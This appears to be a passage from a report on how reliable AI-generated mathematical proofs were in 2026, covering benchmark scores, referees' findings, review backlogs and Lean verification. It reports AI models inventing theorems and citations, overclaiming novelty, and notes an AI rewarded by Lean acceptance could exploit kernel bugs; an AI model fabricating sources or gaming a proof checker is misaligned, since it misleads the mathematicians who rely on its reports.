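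### First Proof, October 2026

GPT-6 Astra had replaced ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as OpenAI's entry by the third batch, which the organisers ran from 2 to 5 October 2026. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymous answers to ten new problems. The project lists the systems on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores:

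| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, but one did better than the model alone and the other did worse. The error rate therefore depends on the whole system and how it is run, not just on the model. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had offered ten months earlier.

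The scoring changed in the third batch. Each answer received a score from −1 to 1 for correctness and counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Giving no answer scored 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Siege, a program from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Its error rate was 40% on the answers it gave, and it left 70% of all the problems unsolved.

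First Proof (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, compared with $117 for its predecessor in June. Over eight months, the leading OpenAI model solved at most two of ten problems in the first batch, five in the second and seven in the third. These scores do not measure progress exactly, because the problems differ and the organisers raised the maximum length of the human proofs from five pages to eight and then twelve. The next batch, planned for January 2027, may make the October figures obsolete too.

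### FrontierMath Erdős, August 2026

First Proof's problems had short human proofs. FrontierMath Erdős, which the research group Epoch AI announced on 1 September 2026, tests whether AI can settle unsolved problems. Bloom picked its 68 hard problems from the 652 then open. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to supply a proof or disproof in Lean.

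Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%). OpenAI's older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. The whole GPT-6 Astra run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per success.

In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more problems. One was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, since its 16 subsets have the sums 0 to 15. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of size n must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such fraction. It had already proved this in the main run, but that attempt cost $405, so the result did not count towards the score.

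Repeated attempts did not help much with the remaining problems. The researchers made 172 complete attempts at 56 of them, and every one failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

These numbers don't measure how often the proofs are wrong, because the kernel had already rejected the wrong ones. A correct argument can also fail if the model cannot formalize it within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, in an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines.

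The choice of problems also matters. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run by a Google DeepMind agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, which other people had chosen to formalize without regard to how interesting they were. The agent settled nine statements, or 2.5%. But those nine, some of which were variants or single parts of a problem, came from seven problems, and only four of those problems were unambiguously solved.

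### How the proofs go wrong

First Proof published its referees' reports, which show how AI proofs fail. The referees often found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail but almost no argument for a difficult step. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 was clear until the most important step, where it offered one vague paragraph, an appeal to "standard arguments" and citations to well-known works that did not contain the claim.

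Some answers relied on invented theorems or definitions. For problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The proposition it described was essentially the statement it had to prove, and Guth's paper contains no such result. For problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept, so its whole argument was about something else.

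AI systems can also misquote a real theorem in a way that is harder to notice. Problem 5 asked whether a random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a published result as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every starting point. Such a result allows exceptions, just as a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly ½, though it almost certainly won't be. The exceptional starting points were the whole difficulty of the problem, and the referees thought a reader from another field could easily miss the error.

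According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, models without internet access often invent papers. When the researchers trained their model to search, it invented far fewer, but it still attributed results to real papers that did not contain them. Readers will miss this error if they only check that the paper exists. In one answer, the model cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that is not in it.

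Other errors were easy to find. Near the start of its answer to problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities about the sizes of the boxes. If both boxes become c times as large in every direction, the left side of each inequality is multiplied by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. The ratio of the right side to the left therefore grows in proportion to c, so inequalities of this form cannot hold at every scale. A referee needed only this calculation to reject them.

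The systems seldom declined to answer, perhaps partly because of their instructions. The prompt that OpenAI supplied for the June test told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof. Even so, at least four of the 19 rejected answers, from three harnesses, were presented as incomplete. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* suggests two other possible causes. Training may reward guessing, and a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Aletheia's separate checking step is meant to counter both.

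A proof can fail even when the claim it argues for is true. In June, Momus argued for wrong answers to problems 1 and 8 and added a false conjecture to problem 3. Most of the other failures were bad arguments for true statements, which the problem itself often supplied. The 56% failure rate is therefore not comparable to Ramanujan's error rate of about 0.3%, which counts false claims. Nearly all of Ramanujan's notebook entries would fail by First Proof's standard because they have no proofs.

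### Old results announced as new

A proof can also be correct but not new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. In fact it had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it.

The mistake arose partly from the word "open". In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe GPT-5's searches and explain that "open" on Bloom's site means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 problems as open, and nobody knew how many had solutions in old papers.

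The searches were still useful. GPT-5 also found partial progress on ten other problems and corrected a misprint in the statement of another. The ten solutions in Weil's claim may all have been correct, but GPT-5 had not discovered any of them.

Google DeepMind's team had the same difficulty two months later, and found searching the literature took longer than checking the proofs. Eight of its 13 meaningful successes (62%) were already in print. The answer to problem 1089 appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were solving an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 selection exam for China's Olympiad team.

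Feng and colleagues point out that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without any sign of this. They searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning for copied solutions and found none, but could not rule out that it had learned one in training. Lean cannot detect such copying, because its kernel does not record where an idea came from.

### Why a list of successes gives no error rate

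On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published its model's solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with formal proofs. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried, so readers cannot tell how often the model succeeds. The success rate would be 50% if the company tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom call such a list "a numerator without a denominator". They draw on a lecture in which Terence Tao said that "successes are announced and failures are not". They add that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts looks as good in an announcement as one that solves it every time.

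Knowing how many problems a model attempted would still not give its error rate. Suppose a model tries 100 problems and solves ten. If it reports that it could not solve the other 90, all its proofs are correct, but if it offers a wrong proof for each of them, 90% of its proofs are wrong. The success rate is 10% either way, but in the second case readers would have to find the 90 wrong proofs.

OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a released result. OpenAI says that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems tried. The company had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The release does not show how many of the other 3,600 or so attempts ended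 in a wrong proof.

### Error rates before and after filtering

The *raw* error rate is the share of wrong answers among everything a system produces. The *released* error rate is the share among the answers left after the system, its developers or outside experts have removed those they think are wrong. Aletheia's run shows how far apart the two can be. If the 13 successes all came from the 27 answers that the specialists vetted, the figures are:

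| Stage | Number | Correct answers to the intended question |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 1.9% |
| Approved by Aletheia and graded by people | 200 | 6.5% |
| Kept after the first human sorting | 27 | 48% |
| Published as successes | 13 | 100% |

Anyone who received Aletheia's 200 answers would have to discard more than nine out of ten, but the published successes alone would give the impression that it made no mistakes.

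The released error rate depends on the filter and also on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a system produces 100 answers:

| Right before filtering | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 63 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 84% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. On hard problems, wrong answers so outnumber right ones that even if the checker passes only a small share of them, they make up much of what it accepts. This may explain much of the gap between Aletheia's results on exercises, where over 82% of its answers were correct, and on open Erdős problems, where only 31.5% were correct under any reading.

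It also means that a developer cannot assume the error rate among released proofs will be the same for hard problems as for easy ones. A filter may remove nearly all the incorrect proofs of routine lemmas, yet most of the proofs that pass it may be wrong when the same system is used on famous conjectures.

Only a lower limit is known for the error rate of the proofs in OpenAI's October release. Within four days, the company had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs (0.8%) and repaired 14 others. Together, these make up 4.6% of the release. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal in frontier mathematics.

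About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs. The other 216 or so did not, and if all 17 known faults were among them, their fault rate would be 8%. Four days is a short time to read even one difficult paper, so these fault rates mostly reflect how much checking had been done. They can only rise as mathematicians read the rest.

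## Who checks machine-made mathematics now, and how far behind are they?

Mathematicians checked the most famous AI proofs of 2026 within days or weeks, but they have not kept up with the ordinary ones. Nobody keeps a single list of unchecked proofs, so the size of the backlog is uncertain. Most available figures are for new papers or possible checkers, not unchecked papers.

### What the figures measure

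The clearest change is the increase in new papers. Mathematicians usually post a paper on the arXiv, a public website, before a journal has refereed it. Craven (2026) reports in *Where will all the papers go?* that the site received 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%. Craven, a mathematician at Birmingham, dates the change to about June, when commercial AI models became useful for research. He thinks he could now produce two papers a day on minor problems in his field and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. He expects submissions in January 2027 to be more than double those of a year earlier.

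Monthly submissions in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics, have almost doubled since 2025, according to Harlev (2026) in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*. Harlev does not know how much of the increase comes from poor papers and how much from people solving real problems faster.

These figures measure arrivals. They suggest a growing backlog only because checking is unlikely to have sped up by half in the same seven months. They also don't separate machine-made mathematics from the rest. Counting papers that disclose AI use would only partly help, because the disclosed use could be anything from finding a reference to writing the whole proof.

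Journal waiting times are not yet much use for measuring the backlog. The London Mathematical Society's figure of 265 days from submission to acceptance dates from 2025, before the increase. At that pace, a paper submitted in August 2026 would wait until April or May 2027 for acceptance, so the effect of the summer's papers will take time to appear.

The supply of referees is harder to measure. Craven explains that editors choose people they know or search for authors who have published in the area. The search now turns up people whose papers AI wrote, and editors have little reason to trust their judgement, so they keep asking the same experts as before. The system also depends on mathematicians refereeing other people's papers so that someone will referee theirs. An author who can write twice as many papers with AI should in fairness referee twice as many, but each report may take as long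 as before.

Anyone can propose an addition, called a pull request, to mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, but a maintainer has to approve it. Mathlib's public dashboard lists the pull requests in the review queue and the total time each has spent there. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a rising number of open pull requests, partly due to AI coding tools, and limited reviewer time.

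*Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports that Mathlib had 28 maintainers and another 49 experienced reviewers in early 2025. The reviewers had given a first approval to 1,659 of 4,986 accepted pull requests. The maintainers approved the other two-thirds without a reviewer's first approval.

Lean automatically checks the proofs submitted to Mathlib, but contributions still wait for human review. *MathlibPR* explains that reviewers judge whether a contribution follows the library's conventions and is worth adding, and that this work has held back the library's growth. Because contributions wait mainly for these judgments, faster proof checking would not clear the queue.

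| Figure | Latest value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New mathematics papers on the arXiv | 6,307 in August 2026 | Arrivals |
| Time to acceptance at the London Mathematical Society's *Journal* | 265 days in 2025 | Waiting time before the increase |
| Mathlib maintainers and reviewers | 28 and 49 in early 2025 | Number of checkers, not how much they can check |
| Open Mathlib pull requests | Rising | A backlog of editorial decisions |
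| AI proofs on the Erdős problems website | Dozens, many without a reader | A backlog of proofs |
| OpenAI's October results without a complete Lean proof | About 216 | The largest possible backlog from that release |

Only the last two rows count unchecked proofs, and both cover a single collection. No figure covers mathematics as a whole.

### Nine mathematicians and a short proof

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős from 1946. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled grid does somewhat better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the rescaled grid. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin,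 a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The AI's proof was 18 pages long, by Epoch AI's count, after people had improved its presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), shortens the argument to about four pages and adds their comments. OpenAI had solicited that paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

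Nine mathematicians signed it and digested the proof, but at most eight of them verified all of it, and possibly far fewer. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Daniel Litt, who had relevant experience, said that two mathematicians at OpenAI asked him to check the proof and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Sawin found a simpler version of one step.

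Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thought the process had gone smoothly because the argument fitted into a few pages and needed only graduate-level number theory. If the digested version had been "a bit longer", he wrote, the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details. This was one of the best-known problems in its field, so readers are likely to have even less patience with a long proof of an obscure result.

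Melanie Matchett Wood believed that if the experts who checked the AI's result had spent a similar amount of time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one themselves. But without the AI's claim, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. If she is right, checking and understanding the result took about as much expert time as discovering it would have. Wood also noted that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work.

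Computers have checked the argument as well. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two versions written in Lean, one of 14,831 lines and another of about 33,000. Both assume two older theorems, and the team behind the shorter version compared its statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a precise mathematical object, along with two other major results in mathematics and computer science. Physicists had used the theory, which is part of the foundation of particle physics, for decades without such a proof. OpenAI gave each result a team of outside experts, which it called shepherds, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The teams were to verify the proofs, write readable explanations, trace earlier work and decide how to release the material.

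The five members of the Yang–Mills team were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov, Arthur Jaffe and David Gross, who chaired it. Jaffe had co-written the 1993 essay that warned against treating announcements as theorems. The team published regular statements under the title *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

The committee relied on Lean to check the steps of the formal proof. In early November its members were comparing the definitions and the theorem with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and the formal version with the informal one. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

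They also concluded that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction is based, a fault that Lean's kernel could not have detected.

The committee had kept the material private while it worked, which caused controversy. On 25 November, about a month after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues argued that a short, fixed delay was useful but that the group applying it should not be the one to set it. They would not hold anything back until physicists had discussed the matter, so they released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. Other researchers had meanwhile sent the committee their own work on Yang–Mills theory. Its five experts had settled one result, and they now had a backlog of submissions that they could not promise to review in full.

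### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Computers did more of the checking for two other famous problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

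OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, so anyone willing to run it can check the mathematics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. It is less clear how many people have read the whole argument. Running the proof also cannot settle the dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had asked whether OpenAI drew on his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which the company denied. OpenAI later credited both with concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority.

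The Riemann hypothesis is a much better documented case. It says that all the complex zeros Ramanujan overlooked in his theory of primes have real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the AI model Claude, consisting of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

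The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four criteria for trusting a Lean proof eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the day after the release, explains how the proof met them:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and obtained the same file.
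- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other proof checkers accepted the proof.

Fukui names two of the people who repeated the checks. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 files and ran an independently written kernel. Michael Rubinstein ran the same tests and found no errors.

None of this required anyone to read the argument. The 250,000 pages are about 25 times as long as the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, and a person who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish them.

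Within a week, however, a rewritten version on 25 November had a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. Readers could also consult a 265-page guide, which relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove, and a commentary by AI agents, which no person had refereed. Fukui notes that mathematicians had not yet read and absorbed the argument as they would an ordinary proof.

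| Result | What people examined | What computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | The argument, which nine mathematicians digested | Two later versions that assume older theorems, and a longer one |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unclear | The whole proof |
| Yang–Mills, October | Definitions, theorem, match with the informal proof, credit | The whole proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | The statement; only partial accounts of the argument by late November | The whole proof |

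### What ordinary results receive

Even a doubtful claim can attract checkers if the problem is famous. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems within hours.

Most claims get far less checking than this. When Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted his long paper on magic squares to a number theory journal, the reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this well-known problem nearly always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. Fukui was advised to formalise the argument instead, and he found the gap by doing so.

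This reviewer made a reasonable bet. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge's claim stood out because he was a serious number theorist and had supplied code that a computer could check. Hardy made a similar judgement about Ramanujan's letter, though he had only the formulas to judge by.

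Experts could not give every result in even one large release the attention that the unit distance result received. Putting nine mathematicians on each of the roughly 216 October results without complete Lean proofs would take about 1,944 assignments.

### Who should do the work?

The most widely supported response is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of 16 people published on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

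The declaration makes human authors responsible for the correctness of everything they publish, however they produced it. It asks them to disclose their use of AI, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible, which would make each check faster. It also suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central argument or a review before submission.

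But the working group also wants mathematicians to keep publishing results in peer-reviewed venues, and says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace community scrutiny. Craven doubts that journals can absorb 50% more submissions, and asks why anyone should submit AI output at all, since a machine does not need a publication to get a job. The two positions conflict most over correct but minor AI proofs, which would join the journals' queue under the declaration but which Craven would keep out.

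Another critique, also called *The Leiden Declaration*, praises the declaration's values but argues that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to serve those values.

Charging for checks would put more of the burden on whoever produces the proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers in the June First Proof test cost $117, or about $12 each. If a specialist took 20 hours to referee one answer and charged $100 an hour, the check would cost $2,000, about 170 times as much. Authors who had to pay this would have reason to read their proofs before submitting them. But the fee would shut out people without funding, including many students, and it would not quickly create more specialists.

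AI companies could more easily afford to pay. OpenAI already recruits outside experts for its most prominent results, as with the unit distance paper and the shepherd teams, but the company then decides which of its results get expert attention. An independent body funded by all the companies could choose instead, though it would still have to find the experts.

### A public place for unchecked proofs

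Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has built a website where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can correct, explain or certify them. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) says he has submitted AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of group theory problems. He has not checked every detail and hopes someone who cares about the problems will.

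ProofForum would make the backlog visible. Before paying for another attempt, researchers could see which problems other people's AI systems had already tried and which arguments had failed. The site could also record who checked a proof, so that checkers got credit. Jaffe and Quinn wanted similar credit for people who prove other people's conjectures.

ProofForum still depends on volunteers, and volunteers have left many of the AI proofs on Bloom's website of Erdős problems unchecked. So ProofForum will need to offer checkers more than a place to find proofs.

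Trombetti does not think that putting everything into Lean would be enough, because mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. He thinks someone who turns 50 pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument has made a real contribution. Nine mathematicians did almost exactly this for the unit distance problem, but that problem is famous.

### Limiting papers or choosing among them

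Some conferences and journals have started to limit what they accept. Harlev points to new submission quotas at the conference ICLR and the journal TMLR, which also gives more weight to clear writing. The conference NeurIPS has acted against AI-written papers in one of its tracks. All three are in machine learning, not pure mathematics. A quota limits the referees' workload at one venue, but authors can send their other papers elsewhere.

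Harlev thinks the deeper problem is that mathematicians get jobs by solving problems first. He recently used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with his adviser making the proof clear, while worrying that someone else would publish first. Anyone who skips that work gains an advantage, so others feel pressure to skip it too. He wants hiring committees and journals to announce now which kinds of work they will reward, without waiting for the whole profession to agree.

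If committees stopped rewarding the number of theorems, the volume of papers might matter less than the choice of which ones to read. Journals already make this choice. Fukui cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said they first ask for quick opinions on a paper's importance and only later have someone check its correctness. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses a similar idea, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's "merely true" proposal, which would send AI-generated contributions to a separate library so that Mathlib's reviewers could concentrate on material worth maintaining.

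Under this approach, most machine-made proofs will never have a careful human reader. That does little harm if nobody needs the theorem. But Trombetti points out that the most valuable part of a paper may be an argument on page twelve that is useful in another field, and an editor who judges the paper by its main theorem will miss it. The unit distance proof was easy to select because Erdős had spent decades telling people that the problem mattered.

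## Does computer-checked proof remove the backlog?

Computer-checked proof can remove the need to read an argument line by line, which is the longest part of checking it. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. That can take five minutes or several days, depending mainly on the definitions the author used. A proof checker such as Lean helps only when a claim comes with a complete formal proof, and fewer than half of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with one.

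### What happens when an AI proof arrives

If an AI system produces a Lean file meant to settle a conjecture, the recipient should first open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the computer. Lean is also a programming language, so a malicious file could delete the recipient's other files.

Lean then builds the file. To check the proof, Lean's kernel calculates what the proof establishes and accepts the proof only if the result matches the theorem's statement.

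Next, the recipient asks Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on. Only the three standard ones should appear:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as equal.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without saying which one.

The keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof, and any theorem that relies on that step has an extra axiom in the list of axioms it depends on.

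A file written to deceive might still interfere with Lean itself. To guard against this, release notes from Lean (2026) recommend a program called Comparator. It takes one file with the trusted statement and another with the submitted proof, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. It can also run the proof through nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

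Finally, someone reads the statement and every definition it uses. If these definitions all come from Mathlib, the reader can rely on the people who have already reviewed and used them. Otherwise the reader has to check the author's definitions. No one has to read the lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the kernel has confirmed that they prove the statement.

### Two bugs in July 2026

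The kernel is itself a program and can contain mistakes. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July 2026. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, so proofs checked with Comparator were safe.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof was invalid, but the file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it without checking one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even with Comparator.

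The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Leonardo de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the kernel never inspected the faulty expression, while the old nanoda did and wrongly accepted it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because the relevant code was translated from the kernel's.

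An author would be very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, since Lean normally catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. But an AI system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its output might find such a bug without anyone intending it. Checking proofs with two kernels helps, provided both are up to date and neither contains code copied from the other.

Kernel errors are also much easier to correct than human errors. The developers had a fix an hour after the report, and anyone could then rerun old proofs on the corrected version. Stanley's invalid refutation of Ramanujan's two-squares claim stood for 36 years.

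### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one its user wanted. For example, every positive whole number is a sum of at most nine positive cubes. The number 23 needs all nine, because the shortest such sum is two 8s and seven 1s.

Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove only that there is a fixed number c such that every positive integer n is a sum of at most c positive cubes. The formal statement should begin "there is a c such that for every n". If the AI instead writes "for every n there is a c", each n can have its own c. That claim is trivial because 1 is a cube, so any n is a sum of n cubes and c = n works.

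A changed definition can cause the same trouble. Suppose the author's definition of a cube allows negative numbers, so that −1 counts as the cube of −1. Then 23 = 27 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1, which is a sum of only five cubes. In fact five are always enough. The number n³ − n is always a multiple of 6, so it equals 6k for some whole number k, and

n = n³ + k³ + k³ + (1 − k)³ + (−1 − k)³

If an author defines cubes using ℤ, the symbol for all whole numbers, when they meant ℕ, which excludes the negative ones, the kernel would correctly accept a theorem saying that every positive whole number is a sum of at most five cubes. This is false for positive cubes, since 23 needs nine. The only sign of the error would be in the definition.

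### The quantifier in the Kepler conjecture

The best-known real case is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal balls cannot fill more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced the original proof in 1998. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that he started the formal version because he was frustrated with the refereeing, which had taken years. A large team finished the formal proof in 2014.

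The formal statement is about balls of radius 1. It says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of ball centres within a distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing by r³ gives an upper limit on the density of about 0.7405 + c/r. The second term shrinks to zero as r grows, so the Kepler conjecture follows.

However, c can be different for each packing. *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"* (Scharf, 2017) points out that limiting the number of balls in a finite container requires one c for all packings. Without it, the formal theorem is trivially true for finite packings. If a packing has N balls, c = N satisfies the inequality because Nr² is never less than N.

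Scharf reworked the argument by hand and showed that a single constant does exist. Hales gives its value as 24,373 and notes that it is not the best possible. With this value, the limit is below 100% only if the container is more than about 94,000 times as wide as a ball.

Kallel and El Louadi use this as their clearest example of a misplaced quantifier, but the choice was deliberate. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) states that one constant works for all packings and that the team formalized only the weaker version. The weaker version is enough for the conjecture. Someone could later mistakenly cite the formal theorem for a stronger result that it does not contain.

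Hales was more worried about how the project combined work from two programs. The team had checked a classification of graphs in Isabelle and the rest of the proof in HOL Light. Someone translated the conclusion of the classification by hand, and HOL Light used it as an unproved assumption. Hales calls this translation the "weakest link" in the project. Both programs could have missed a mistake in it even if they worked perfectly.

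### How far the cost has fallen

The Kepler formalization took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI systems produced larger formalizations in weeks, according to a post by Kevin Buzzard that skybrian quotes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

On 26 May, six days after OpenAI announced its unit distance result, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had formalized the argument. That version assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Buzzard and others had been trying to formalize the theorem's area, global class field theory, a goal that in 2025 had seemed like "a fantasy". On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed only the axioms. GPT-5.6 Sol had written it in three weeks.

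| Formalization | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, finished in 2014 | About 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
| Mathlib, by July 2026 | 2.3 million | Nine years |
| Unit distance, June 2026 | 1.2 million | Three weeks |
| A question of Grothendieck's, July 2026 | 1,076 | Four hours |

At the Kepler team's rate, 1.2 million lines would have taken 48 work-years. The comparison is rough because AI systems may use many more lines than a person would for the same argument. Buzzard found some of the code horrible and some decent, while Mathlib's reviewers insist on code that other people can maintain. But a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the quality of the code.

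The last row of the table shows how quickly a check can go. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. About 60 years before this check, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether a similar rule holds for group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups. On 11 July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that Sol had found. Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version.

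The formal proof, written by Anthropic's model Fable, arrived four hours later. Buzzard scanned the file for dangerous code and compiled it. In under five minutes, he confirmed that the proof was valid and that it established the existence of a counterexample, stated using only concepts from Mathlib. He did not have to read the 12 pages, and the claim never joined a backlog.

Formalizing an argument can also expose errors that a reader has missed. That same month, Buzzard gave an AI-written account of a related theory to a company called Logos to formalize with its tool. The tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, a mistake Buzzard had not noticed when he read the account.

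### Ten results and 218 definitions

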